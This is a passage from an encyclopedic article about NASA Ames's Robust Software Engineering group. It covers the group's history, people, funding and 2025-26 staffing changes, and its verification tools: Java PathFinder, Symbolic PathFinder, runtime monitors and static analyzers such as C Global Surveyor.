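# The Robust Software Engineering group at NASA Ames: history, members and research program

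## The group's history, people and funding

Robust Software Engineering (RSE) is a research group in the Intelligent Systems Division of NASA's Ames Research Center, at Moffett Field in California. Its researchers build tools that find errors in software or prove that certain errors are absent, and they try those tools on software for spacecraft, aircraft and air traffic. The group grew out of a small team around the computer scientist Michael Lowry at Ames in the early 1990s. NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* states the group's goal as making NASA's mission software more reliable and the people who write it more productive.

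Three terms recur throughout the group's work. Verification and validation (V&V) means checking that software meets its specification and that the specification describes what users need. Formal methods are techniques that analyze software mathematically instead of only running it on test cases. The analysis can cover every run of a program, or at least of a simplified model of it, while each test covers only one run. Certification is an authority's official acceptance, based on evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States.

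### From Amphion to Robust Software Engineering

When the division formed in 1990, one of its three branches was the Artificial Intelligence Research Branch, according to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division History*. Lowry's team worked there on program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should compute. Their system, Amphion, addressed the difficulty of learning SPICELIB, a well-made Fortran subroutine library from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Planetary scientists could use the library to plan observations, but learning it could seem like more work than writing the code from scratch.

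*AMPHION*, by Lowry, Philpot and colleagues, gives the example of a scientist who wants the angle of sunlight at the point on Jupiter nearest the Galileo spacecraft. The scientist draws a diagram of the geometry, and Amphion turns it into a theorem stating that, for any given time, there is an angle that has the relations shown in the diagram to the Sun, the planet and the spacecraft. SNARK, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI International, then looks for a proof. The proof must be constructive, meaning it must produce the angle and not merely show that one exists. It produces a nested expression made of library routines, which a last stage writes out as Fortran. *Transformation Systems at NASA Ames*, by Buntine, Fischer and colleagues, reports that a specification of about 30 lines yields about 100 lines of code. The Jupiter program took 52 seconds of computing time, and only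 four of the first hundred or so programs took more than three minutes.

Such a program was guaranteed correct only relative to the "domain theory", the set of axioms that described solar-system geometry and the behavior of each subroutine, so a false axiom could give a wrong program with a valid proof. A specialist in the library and specialists in automated logic worked together for three months to write the first version of that theory. The programs were straight sequences of subroutine calls with no branches.

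By the time Buntine and colleagues wrote, the team had become the Automated Software Engineering group and had expanded its work beyond Amphion. One new project generated data-analysis programs from statistical models, with a Mars rover's mineral spectrometer as an intended application. Another was the first version of Java PathFinder, a translator that let an existing model checker (a program that searches all reachable states of a system for one that breaks a stated property) work on Java code. The group had just found five errors in software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft by manually translating code, and wanted to avoid doing that again.

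A later synthesis system for navigation, Amphion/NAV, generated C++ code that combines noisy sensor readings into an estimate of a vehicle's position, velocity and attitude. Its more original feature was the documentation it produced for that code. It could trace each statement back through the proof and explain in English which part of the specification the statement came from, so that a human reviewer could check the explanation. Commercial code generators of the time worked as black boxes, so verifying their input seldom counted toward certifying their output.

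NASA now marks program synthesis "not currently active" on the group's page, while the number of analysis tools has grown. The group's name also changed. NASA's *Intelligence Report*, the division's report for 2004-05, lists Lowry as the contact for a research area called Reliable Software Systems. A year later, NASA's *Exploration Research* calls the area Robust Software Engineering and still lists Lowry. Between the two publications, in April 2005, the division changed its own name from Computational Sciences to Intelligent Systems.

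### Lowry's case for the research

Lowry gave his fullest argument for why a space agency should fund this work in 2002, after a series of Mars mission failures. Mars Polar Lander had most probably crashed because the jolt of its legs unfolding set a touchdown flag, which the software later read and shut off the engines about 30 meters above the surface. Flight software was also growing fast, from 3,000 lines on Voyager in 1977 to 160,000 on Mars Pathfinder twenty years later and 1.7 million on the International Space Station.

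Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, turned that growth into a forecast of failures. If every component of a program interacted with every other, the number of interactions would rise with the square of the program's size. Real programs are sparser. The software economist Barry Boehm had fitted cost and schedule data from many projects, and the fit gave an exponent of about 1.2 instead of 2. Lowry assumed that critical errors grow in the same way and set the level from recent deep-space missions, at 0.4 expected errors in 100,000 lines. For a program of L lines the expected number of mission-critical errors is then

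E = 0.4 × (L / 100,000)^1.2

A construction tool generates a long program from a short specification, so in principle the number of errors depends on the length of the specification rather than the program. An analysis tool doesn't change the program's length but removes some of its errors, so it multiplies E by the fraction it misses. The table applies the formula separately to a generator that turns each line of specification into ten lines of code and to an analyzer that finds 90% of critical errors.

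| Lines of code | No new tools | Tenfold code generator | Analyzer that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 100 | 6.3 | 10 |

In theory the generator does better, because with an exponent above 1, shortening a program brings a more than proportional benefit. Amphion's actual expansion, from 30 lines to 100, would help less, reducing the million-line figure from 6.3 to about 1.5. Lowry also warned that the simple version of the argument fails for the software NASA cares about most, because certification costs more than development there and a generator that optimizes its code can itself introduce unwanted interactions. Analysis is hard too, since an analyzer would have to find about 99.6% of the critical errors to make a million-line program as safe as a 10,000-line one.

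Other research communities were responsible for two further remedies in the paper. Better management of the development process lowers the exponent to about 1.1 in mature organizations, and fault-tolerant design lets a spacecraft survive undetected errors.

Lowry wrote that the model "has not been validated", and it is best read as showing a trend. Its exponent comes from data on money and time, not error counts, and its overall error level is based on a handful of missions. Lowry also treated a 40% probability of a critical error as an average of 0.4 errors, but if errors occur independently, that average gives about a 33% chance of at least one. On the same assumption, a program of 200,000 lines, the size beyond which Lowry saw little chance of an error-free mission, would still have about a 40% chance of having no critical errors. At a million lines the chance falls to about 0.2%, so Lowry's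 main point, that very large programs have little chance of an error-free mission, still holds.

### Leaders and members

Lowry soon took on work well outside the group. According to NASA's *Dr. Michael Lowry*, Lowry was software architect for NASA's lunar surface systems from 2008 to 2011 and led the software side of the 2010 investigation into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. From 2012 to 2015 Lowry was chief scientist of META, a project at the US defense research agency DARPA on designing systems that are correct by construction. Since 2015 Lowry has led the Autonomy Operating System project, which aims to develop an artificial pilot that can navigate and communicate in ordinary airspace. The group's page lists Lowry among its affiliates, as chief scientist.

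Joseph Coughlan led RSE from 2009 to 2015. Guillaume Brat, a specialist in flight software assurance, led it at some point afterwards. GrammaTech's undated interview *To the Moon and Beyond* introduces Brat as the group's lead. In August 2025 Adrian Agogino, a member of the group, presented its research to an FAA meeting on machine learning. The slides, *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025), list Brat and Sandy Lozito as the leads. By February 2026 NASA's page listed Lozito as acting lead, Brat as a member and the deputy's post as unfilled. The page was unchanged that August.

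The group's page lists Misty Davies only as a member. Davies could have led the group between Coughlan's term and Brat's first dated appearance as lead, but there is no evidence of this, including in NASA's accounts of Davies's career. In *Misty Davies*, Davies recalls joining Ames as an intern, returning as a contractor in 2008 and becoming a NASA employee in August 2009, to work on next-generation flight software. By 2024 Davies was the division's associate chief for aeronautics systems and a technical advisor on safety to the aeronautics program that funds much of RSE's work, according to NASA's *Dr. Misty Davies* (2024). From September 2025 to June 2026 Davies was chief of the division, which is one level above RSE.

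That page lists 37 group members and 20 people under Core Avionics and Software Technologies (CAST), with two people on both lists. It is a rough guide at best, since it still listed Davies as an ordinary member when Davies was division chief. One of the 37, Thomas Pressburger, was already a co-author on Amphion.

Many of these people have never been NASA employees. The Buntine paper has eight authors, and only Lowry gave NASA Ames as his sole affiliation. Three worked at Ames through the contractor Recom, one worked there through the research institute RIACS, and the other three were at universities. The mix was similar a quarter of a century later. *Robust Software Engineering at NASA Ames Research Center* (Hulse, Irshad and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the group to the quantum-computing company Rigetti, had six speakers, of whom three were at Ames, two came from the contractor KBR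 and one came from the contractor Wyle. KBR supplies the division with researchers and engineers under a contract called ISRDS-3, and one of them, Ignacio López-Francos, is on RSE's list. The arrangement lets the group hire specialists without a civil-service post for each, but it ties their jobs to contracts and project money.

CAST is the part of the group that writes flight software instead of tools for checking it. NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division Organizational Chart* places it under RSE, and it works on small spacecraft. Brat told GrammaTech that the team works in cycles of two to three weeks, running automatic tests and verification tools on its own code as it changes. It runs the same tools on open-source components mostly when a new version arrives. Because both kinds of work are in one group, the researchers have easy access to real flight code, though the boundary between the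 two may have shifted. NASA's *Dr. Brian Kempa* describes Kempa as an Ames engineer with a doctorate in runtime verification and formal methods who works on flight software for the four Starling satellites, and places Kempa in an "Integrated Flight Systems area" that does not appear on the chart.

### Where the money came from

RSE has been funded by a succession of NASA programs, and its research topics have changed with them. At the start of the 2000s, the concern was dependable software in general. SpaceNews reported that Ames had agreed to award Carnegie Mellon University $23.3 million over five years for a High-Dependability Computing Program, including $2.9 million in the first year for researchers at the university and its partners. Lowry managed the program for NASA. Although this money went outside Ames, the program was meant to develop a way of measuring dependability by experiment,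 which Lowry's error model badly lacked.

NASA's *Special Notice* describes two testbeds for those experiments. One imitated a computer network then planned for crews on the space station. The other was to use the Mission Data System, JPL's framework of reusable flight software. NASA expected to move a good part of that framework from C++ to Java, the language that the group's model checker could read.

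A larger program of the same years, Engineering for Complex Systems, had $23.6 million in fiscal 2002 and $27.4 million in 2003. About half went to its Resilient Systems and Operations project, which included software development. These sums covered several NASA centers, so they only set an upper limit on what Lowry's group could have received. The National Research Council's *Report of the Panel on Engineering for Complex Systems*, an outside review, judged the individual tasks generally good and the staff excellent with few exceptions. But the panel expected only small, incremental benefits for particular missions, and it asked for measurable goals in every task. It also noted that at the start of its review the program had paid too little attention to software problems specific to NASA.

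In January 2004, President George W. Bush announced the Vision for Space Exploration, which turned NASA's focus to the Moon. NASA's new exploration directorate funded a first batch of proposals from the agency's own centers. In one of them, Reliable Software Engineering, Lowry promised automated testing, methods for checking a large system piece by piece, and program synthesis combined with verification of the resulting code. By the following year's report, the group described its work in terms of Project Constellation, the program to build the new crew vehicle. NASA expected the vehicle's software to exceed even the space station's.

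Aeronautics was a side interest at that point. The same report describes a test, planned for 2006, of a neural network that would help a pilot fly a damaged F-15. An Ames tool would estimate during the flight how far the network could be trusted. Aeronautics became the group's main work from about 2010, first under NASA's Aviation Safety Program and later under the System-Wide Safety (SWS) project. SWS paid for research on complex autonomous systems, which Brat (2025) summarized in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* at a closeout workshop in April 2025. Brat reported that the research had created or updated more than ten tools and that its partners included Boeing, General Electric and several developers of self-flying aircraft.

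### The cuts of 2025 and the group's position in 2026

Three months after that workshop, NASA announced that nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of its workforce, had chosen to leave under the Trump administration's deferred resignation program (Michigan Public, *Nearly 4,000 NASA employees opt to leave agency through deferred resignation program*, 2025). About 870 chose to leave in the first round and about 3,000 in the second, according to *One Fifth of NASA’s Workforce Take Voluntary Departure Options*, and NASA expected to keep about 14,000 civil servants. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut NASA's budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion and its civil service from 17,391 to 11,853. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reported that federal personnel data through January 2026 showed NASA's workforce down 24% since President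 Trump took office.

Those figures cover the whole agency, and the effect on the division is harder to determine. The division had about 250 civil servants and contractors in 2004-05 and, by NASA's count, approximately 300 staff in January 2009. In August 2026 NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division* put the number at over 400, including student interns. By late November NASA had rewritten the page and changed the figure to "300+". The lower figure could reflect a loss of staff, an update to an old number, or a count that leaves out the interns.

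Turnover among managers is easier to see. David Alfano, division chief for nine years, left the post in September 2025. Davies held it for nine months, and Richard Papasin took over as acting chief in June 2026. Lozito was acting head of RSE, so both the group and its division had temporary heads. Their main aeronautics sponsor, SWS, also had an acting manager and an acting deputy, according to NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project Leadership*, updated on June 22, 2026. The same page lists Coughlan as senior technical advisor for autonomy and Davies as safety liaison. NASA does not connect any of these changes to the resignations. The closeout of the autonomy research does not prove a cut either, because NASA designs such "technical challenges" to end.

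RSE may no longer exist under that name. In July 2026 NASA's *Richard Papasin*, a profile of the acting chief, listed four technical areas in the division, including Robust Software Engineering. A later version of the profile lists three: Autonomous Systems and Robotics, Aerospace Computing Innovations, and Mission Critical Software. Only the first is an old name. Yet in late November the division's rewritten page still listed the original four, including RSE. Most likely, NASA has reorganized the division but not yet corrected all its pages, and most of RSE now belongs to Mission Critical Software. This is a guess from the titles, because NASA has not published which people or projects went where.

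## Java PathFinder and Symbolic PathFinder

The group's work on model checking began with the Remote Agent, an AI controller that Ames and JPL built to run a spacecraft from high-level goals instead of detailed commands from the ground. It flew on Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technology. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an Executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis program watched for failures. The Executive ran many tasks concurrently, so their steps could interleave differently from one run to the next. A test exercises only one interleaving, and the engineers usually can't choose which.

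A model checker explores the states a program can reach. A state consists of the values of all variables and each task's position in its code. The checker starts from the program's initial state and generates every state that could come next, continuing until it has covered all reachable states or found a violation of a stated property. When it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there so a programmer can replay them.

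### The Remote Agent before flight

In April and May 1997 the group applied an existing model checker, SPIN, to the core of the Executive. SPIN reads only its own modeling language, so the researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as a 500-line model. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the rewriting took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about one week, and SPIN typically needed no more than 20 seconds to check a model.

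The model covered the part of the Executive that stops tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needs the camera on, for example, first locks that condition in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background process called the daemon compares the table with a database of what is actually true on board. If a locked condition fails, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it. The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that tasks always learn of a broken condition. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the rule about broken conditions is

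□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "then or at some later moment".

Of the five errors the group found, three broke the rule about informing tasks, one broke the rule about releasing locks, and one only made some code run twice. The lock error occurred because the programmers had protected a task's cleanup code against interruption, except for the instruction that released the lock, so an interrupt at that moment left the lock in place permanently. The Remote Agent's developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the concurrency errors.

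Nobody proved that the 500-line model preserved the errors of the 3,000-line program. All five errors in the model were also in the Lisp code, but the simplification could have hidden others.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of May 17, 1999. By seven the next morning it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, and then a command failed to execute. The Executive had stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Engineers found the cause in the code by late afternoon, and that Friday they ran a six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had had too little testing and the error was very unlikely to recur.

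The error involved two tasks that wake each other with signals called events. Each event has a counter that goes up with every signal, so that a task can check for new signals before it goes to sleep. The deadlock took four steps:

1. Task A compares the counter for event 1 with the value it last recorded. The two are equal, so A's next instruction is to wait for event 1.
2. Before A executes that instruction, task B signals event 1. The counter goes up and the signal wakes every task that is waiting for it, but A is not yet waiting.
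3. A executes the wait and goes to sleep. It has missed the signal.
4. B waits for event 2, which only A can send. Neither task can ever wake the other.

The fix is to put the check and the wait inside a critical section, code during which the scheduler cannot switch tasks. Without one, the error occurs only if a signal arrives in the brief gap between two instructions. More than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's testbed had never produced that timing.

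One of the five errors from 1997 had this form. The daemon checked its counters, found nothing new, and then missed a signal that arrived just before it went to sleep. Visser, Havelund and colleagues report in *Model Checking Programs* that the pattern that failed in flight occurred in several places in the code, and that the programmers had included the critical section in all the others.

### The weekend exercise

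The Remote Agent team gave Lowry's group the Executive's source code that Friday and challenged them to find the error. The group decided to finish before the team returned from JPL on Monday, and split into two halves. The first half read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these lines to the second half, explaining the data structures but not what they suspected. The second half wrote a small Java model of the lines and checked it with the first version of Java PathFinder. By Sunday morning the tool had found the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

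This was much easier than searching the whole Executive. People had already narrowed down the code by reading it, and they knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Members of both halves also recognized the pattern from 1997. Havelund and colleagues say all this themselves, and they credit the model checker with demonstrating an error that people already suspected, which is a fair description of its role.

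They also explain why the group, which had found this kind of error in 1997, did not catch another of the same kind before launch. The 1997 study was meant to evaluate the technology, and the group had neither the assignment nor the staff to model the whole Executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study ended. This shows a weakness of manual translation, since a result holds for only one version of the code and each new version can mean more weeks of modeling.

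The group later found a way to locate the error with less of a hint. Eraser, an algorithm that looks for variables shared by tasks without a common lock, immediately flagged the unprotected reading of the counter. Java PathFinder then used that warning to restrict its search to the two tasks involved and found the deadlock, all within 25 seconds. But the researchers ran this on an enlarged version of their Java model rather than the original Lisp, so the result still relied heavily on the earlier inspection.

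### From a translator to a virtual machine

The first Java PathFinder, the translator, took eight months to write. It handled threads, exceptions and objects, but some features of Java, such as floating-point numbers, had no counterpart in SPIN's language. The translator also needed source code, and programmers often have only the compiled form of a library.

For the second version, the group wrote its own Java virtual machine, the program that executes compiled Java instructions. An ordinary virtual machine runs a program forward once, but the group's can also save a state, return to it and try a different continuation. Visser and colleagues report that SPIN was at least ten times faster, but they accepted the slower speed in order to cover the whole language and build a tool that others could extend.

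Any such tool faces state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a program gets larger. Ten tasks with eleven possible positions each have 11^10, or about 26 billion, combined positions, not counting the values of variables. Java PathFinder needed several techniques to handle this growth.

Java PathFinder compresses states to save memory. It must store the states it has visited, or it could revisit the same ones forever, and a Java state contains every object and every unfinished method call. Most steps change only a small part of the state, so Java PathFinder stores each distinct part once in a table and records a state as a list of table positions, which are also quick to compare. With compression, 512 megabytes could hold millions of states. When the group also used the compressed form to return to earlier states, speed rose from at most 1,500 states per second to between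 6,000 and 10,000.

Symmetry reduction makes the checker treat states as equal if they differ only in where objects are stored in memory. Partial-order reduction skips alternative orderings of steps that cannot affect each other. On a small program with two independent threads, the full search visited 258 states. Symmetry reduction alone cut that to 105, partial-order reduction alone to 68, and the two together to 38. Lowry reported that compression and symmetry reduction each often saved about a factor of ten on typical programs.

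Abstraction replaces detailed data with something coarser. The Remote Agent's event counters can grow without limit, which gives the program infinitely many states. For the weekend exercise, the researchers made the counter wrap around after three values, without proving that this was safe. A later tool removed the counters and kept only yes-or-no facts, such as whether a task's recorded count equals the event's current count. When the event's counter goes up, this fact becomes false if the two counts were equal. If they already differed, the tool may not be able to determine whether they now match, so the model checker tries both possibilities.

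An abstract program of this kind can do everything the original can do and possibly more. If it has no errors, neither does the original, but an error in the abstract program may not exist in the original. Corina Păsăreanu, then at Kansas State University, added a mode to Java PathFinder that searches only paths on which the abstract program makes no nondeterministic choices. Any error on such a path also exists in the original. If the mode finds none, the original may still have errors.

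Lowry measured the progress by how many lines of code one person could analyze in a day, giving figures of 30 for 1997 and 1,000 for 2002. The 1997 figure is plausible, since the Remote Agent modeling works out to about 50 lines per person per day. The 2002 figure is harder to check, and the measure depends heavily on how much code the analyst removes beforehand. Program size remained the main limit. Visser and colleagues thought it might become possible to analyze programs of up to 10,000 lines, but called it naive to expect success at 100,000 or more, a size that Mars Pathfinder's flight software had already exceeded.

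### An aircraft operating system

The group tested model checking on DEOS, a real-time operating system that Honeywell developed for business aircraft. Testing had missed a subtle error in time partitioning, the mechanism that guarantees each thread its share of processor time, but Honeywell's developers had found it by reading the code. They gave the group a slice of the C++ code that contained the error, without saying what the error was. The researchers translated the slice for SPIN, which found the error.

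They then repeated the analysis in Java to see whether the new tool could handle the code more directly. The program and its simulated environment came to 1,443 lines, the largest anyone had tried to check with Java PathFinder. The first runs lasted hours and found nothing. When the researchers switched on partial-order reduction, the error appeared almost at once.

By this time the error was known, and one of the DEOS developers wrote a 92-line check to recognize it. The Java experiment therefore tested whether the tool could reach a known error, which is easier than discovering one. Researchers at Kansas State further reduced the computation needed for the search. They found that only one of the program's 92 data fields directly influenced the property, and they tracked only whether that field and two related ones were positive, negative or zero. Java PathFinder then found the error in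 312 steps instead of 471.

### Symbolic execution

The methods so far deal mainly with the order of events. Input values create a separate problem, because a program that reads two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols that stand for any value and works out which inputs lead down each path. Take this fragment:

```
if (x > 10)
    if (x + y == 0)
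        error();
```

The tool starts with x = X and y = Y and with no restriction on either. At the first test it splits the run in two, one branch for X ≤ 10 and one for X > 10. The second branch splits again at the next test. Each path now has a path condition, a formula that its inputs must satisfy, and the condition for reaching the error is

X > 10 and X + Y = 0

A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such formulas, can immediately return X = 11 and Y = −11. A random test has only about a one in 8.6 billion chance of finding a suitable pair. There are 2,147,483,637 values of x above 10, each with exactly one matching y, so about 2^31 of the 2^64 possible pairs work.

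Symbolic PathFinder adds symbolic execution to Java PathFinder. In *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008) describe giving the virtual machine a second set of instructions and attaching to each piece of data a label that can hold a symbolic expression. Addition on ordinary numbers works as usual, but if either number has a symbolic label, the result gets a label such as X + Y. When a branch depends on a symbol, the model checker explores both sides, backing up whenever the solver finds that a path condition has no solution. The program can therefore run normally up to the method of interest and switch to symbols there.

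If a loop runs n times and n is symbolic, each further iteration adds another path, and the search might never end. The tool stops at a depth the user sets, so when it finds no error, the result covers only the paths up to that depth.

The results also depend on how the solver models arithmetic. An example in the 2008 paper computes the difference between two integers, x and y, and asserts that it is positive. Symbolic execution correctly finds that the assertion fails when they are equal. It also rules out the path on which x is greater than y but x − y is not positive. That path is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but Java's 32-bit integers wrap around when they overflow, so x = 2 billion and y = −2 billion give a negative difference and the assertion fails.

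### The Onboard Abort Executive

The paper's main trial was on the Onboard Abort Executive, prototype software for Project Constellation's crew vehicle. During ascent, it monitors the vehicle, checks for broken flight rules, and picks the safest abort mode for the crew. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had been writing its tests by hand. The group analyzed a Java model of about 600 lines with about 65 inputs.

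The researchers wrote safety requirements into the code as assertions, for example that a broken flight rule must always lead to an abort, and told the tool to produce tests for every flight rule and abort mode. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared three ways of getting those tests:

| Method | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | More than 20 hours | Not all combinations of rules and aborts |
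| Random inputs | Not reported | A few flight rules, no aborts |
| Symbolic PathFinder | Less than 1 minute | All flight rules and aborts, with about 200 tests |

Random inputs did badly for the same reason as in the small example, but the problem was worse here because a typical test had to satisfy 70 to 85 conditions at once.

The analysis also found a case in which the software detected a broken rule but did not select an abort, and the developers corrected it. Johnson's engineers then ran the generated tests on the next version of the software, and one test revealed a bigger problem, a design error whose correction affected several other modules. They did not have to rerun the analysis to find it, which is a practical advantage of producing tests instead of a verdict.

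The minute of computing time does not include the work people did to set up the problem. Some early tests were physically impossible, including one with the vehicle moving at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of zero. The researchers excluded such cases using limits from specialists and flight simulations, and widened the simulated ranges slightly to avoid excluding real failures. They also made the tool backtrack whenever a second flight rule was broken, because the prototype was not designed for simultaneous violations. The final tests therefore provide little evidence of how the software would behave if several things went wrong together, which could easily happen in a real ascent emergency.

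### Counting solutions

Later versions of the tool can estimate how likely a path is, as well as whether it exists. In a later talk, *Symbolic PathFinder*, Păsăreanu explains the method with two inputs that each have 100 equally likely values. If a failure occurs when one input has any of 30 values and the other any of 20, its probability is 30 × 20 / 10,000, or 6%. The same kind of calculation applies to the 32-bit example above. Inputs to real software are rarely equally likely, so the user has to supply a profile of expected use, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that profile.

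DARPA funded use of the tool in its STAC program, which looked for security weaknesses in how much time or memory software consumes. In a test text processor, the tool found a sorting routine that took five minutes on a file of 6,000 different words but only a few seconds on one with 6,001. An attacker could have used the slow case to tie up a server. Solution counting also measured how much information about a secret leaks through a program's running time. When a four-bit password check stops at the first wrong bit, its timing reveals 1.875 bits on average, compared with about 0.34 bits from its answer alone.

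### Maintenance and use in 2025 and 2026

NASA released Java PathFinder as open source in April 2005, according to Google Summer of Code's *The JPF team*, although *Java Pathfinder at SV-COMP 2019* (2019) gives the year as 2004. It has been a community project since about 2016. NASA's software catalog still lists the core program as an Ames release, but much of the recent development has come through Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software under experienced mentors.

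Cyrille Artho, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was the mentor for the core in 2025 and 2026. Much of the work is keeping up with new versions of Java. Khawaja (2025), in *Google Summer of Code 2025 Final Work Product*, reports 14 contributions to the core in five months, including support for records and sealed classes, two features of Java 17, which came out in 2021. The JPF team's *Project Ideas* (2026) still lists both features as gaps, in the same words as the year before, so either the support is incomplete or nobody has updated the list.

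Symbolic PathFinder has a partly separate set of maintainers. The JPF team's *GSoC 2025 Project Ideas* (2025) lists Păsăreanu, Elena Sherman and Soha Hussein as possible mentors. According to Google Summer of Code, Sherman and Hussein also mentored a project on the tool in 2024, together with Yannic Noller. The 2025 ideas included better handling of text and using language models to find rules that simplify formulas before they reach the solver. The 2026 list has no project on Symbolic PathFinder itself, but it has one on Java Ranger, a tool built on top of it that merges several paths into a single formula so the solver has fewer formulas to check.

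Most of the recent users are researchers. SoSy-Lab (2026) lists Java Ranger as a regular entrant in the 2026 software verification competition and Symbolic PathFinder as an unranked participant. The developers of the tools for TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, use Java PathFinder to test some of their data structures, according to the docs.tlapl.us page *Java Path Finder*, last changed in September 2024. Păsăreanu, who has worked for both Carnegie Mellon University and Ames, has extended symbolic execution to neural networks.

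## Static analysis, written requirements and runtime monitors

In the early 2000s the group compared its model checker with three other ways of finding errors. It tested all four on the Rover Executive, a program that carried out plans on K9, an experimental planetary rover at Ames. A plan lists tasks and their conditions, for example that one drive must start within 10 seconds of the end of another. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe the controlled experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. Eight people took part, two for each method, and each spent 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the program, for a combined 384 hours.

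The testing team ran the program on plans that the team had written, and the model-checking team used Java PathFinder. The runtime-analysis team had two tools that examine a program as it runs. Java PathExplorer infers possible deadlocks and data races from a single run, even if none occurred in that run. In a data race, several threads use a variable at the same time and at least one of them changes it. DBRover checks a run against formulas in temporal logic. The static-analysis team used PolySpace, a commercial tool that examines C code without running it.

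The organizers took 12 real defects from the program's version history and put them back into the code. They used one for training, and another turned out to be unreachable. That left four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in carrying out plans. The table covers the data race, the errors in carrying out plans, and the three deadlocks that Brat and colleagues discuss individually.

| Defect | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
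|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found early | Found early |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found in the last version only |
| Five plan errors | Fewest found | Most found | In between |

Java PathExplorer could not have found the most complex deadlock because it detects tasks that take locks in opposite orders. The tasks in this deadlock were waiting for signals, as in the deadlock on Deep Space 1. The testers had intended to try malformed plans but didn't do so systematically, and they missed the two plan errors that such plans cause.

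Brat and colleagues write that their results "can not be generalized", and with two people per method, one person's skill could explain much of the difference between methods. The choice of defects probably favored testing, because the developers had already found all of them in ordinary work. The model-checking team also had advantages, since one member had helped develop Java PathFinder and the organizers gave the team ready-made abstractions and a generator of all plans up to a chosen size. The teams also reported 18 apparently new errors, which the organizers left out of the comparison because they couldn't tell how many were distinct. Model checking had found only two of these, so the omission probably makes model checking look better. The result for concurrency errors is the most believable, since a tester has little control over how threads interleave.

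The static-analysis team worked on different code and looked for different errors, so its results were not comparable. Long runs took about eight hours, and one took 23. The tool gave so many warnings that the team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. The runtime team complained that writing a formula for every plan was constant extra work, and for simple plans it often just read the program's output. The group's later tools address both teams' problems.

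### Ranges instead of values

PolySpace and the group's own analyzers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyzer replaces the exact value of a variable with a set that is certain to contain it, most simply a range, and follows that range through the code. Take a loop that fills an array of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9:

```
int a[10];
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
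    a[i] = 0;
```

The analyzer writes an equation for the range of i at each point. H is the range at the loop's test, B the range in the body, and N the range after i goes up by one:

H = [0, 0] ∪ N

B = H ∩ (−∞, 9]

N = B + 1

Here ∪ gives the smallest range that covers both sides. At first H is [0, 0], so B is [0, 0] and N is [1, 1], which extends H to [0, 1]. Continuing one step at a time would be very slow for a loop that runs a million times. Because the upper bound keeps growing, the analyzer raises it straight to infinity, which is called widening. It then applies the equations again to tighten the result. With H = [0, ∞), the test i < 10 gives B = [0, 9], and so N = [1, 10] and H = [0, 10]. These ranges satisfy all three equations, and every access in the body is safe.

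After the loop, i is exactly 10. If the next line wrote to a[i], the write would go past the end of the array, and the analyzer could report it as a definite error. Brat's *Software Verification for Space Applications* shows an error of this form from a science payload on the International Space Station.

Ranges can also be too loose. Suppose the body of the loop contains these two lines:

```
j = i + 3;
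a[j - i] = 0;
```

The index is always 3, so the access is safe. But an analyzer that stores only a separate range for each variable records that i is in [0, 9] and j is in [3, 12], not how they are related. It computes the range of j − i as [3 − 9, 12 − 0], or [−6, 12], and raises a false alarm. An analyzer that also stores bounds on the differences between pairs of variables retains j − i = 3 and raises no alarm. The extra precision takes much more computation. According to Arthaud, in *IKOS*, the work for plain ranges grows in proportion to the number of variables, while the work for difference bounds grows with its cube. For a hundred variables, that means a hundred units of work for plain ranges and a million for difference bounds.

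An analyzer of this kind never reports an unsafe operation as safe, provided its assumptions about the program hold, but it can leave many operations undecided. The group measures this by precision, the percentage of checks that the tool can classify as safe or unsafe.

### C Global Surveyor and IKOS

On NASA's C code, PolySpace could handle only 20,000 to 40,000 lines at a time, and after 8 to 12 hours it left 20% of its checks as warnings. Venet and Brat (2004), in *Precise and Efficient Static Array Bound Checking for Large Embedded C Programs*, describe the group's response, C Global Surveyor. They designed it for the flight software of Mars Pathfinder and the missions that reused its code. These programs pass pointers to thousands of small functions, so the tool analyzes many functions separately for each place that calls them. It stores limits on the differences between variables only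 within small groups of related variables, averaging about five per group. One function that had taken 15 minutes to analyze then took about 10 seconds.

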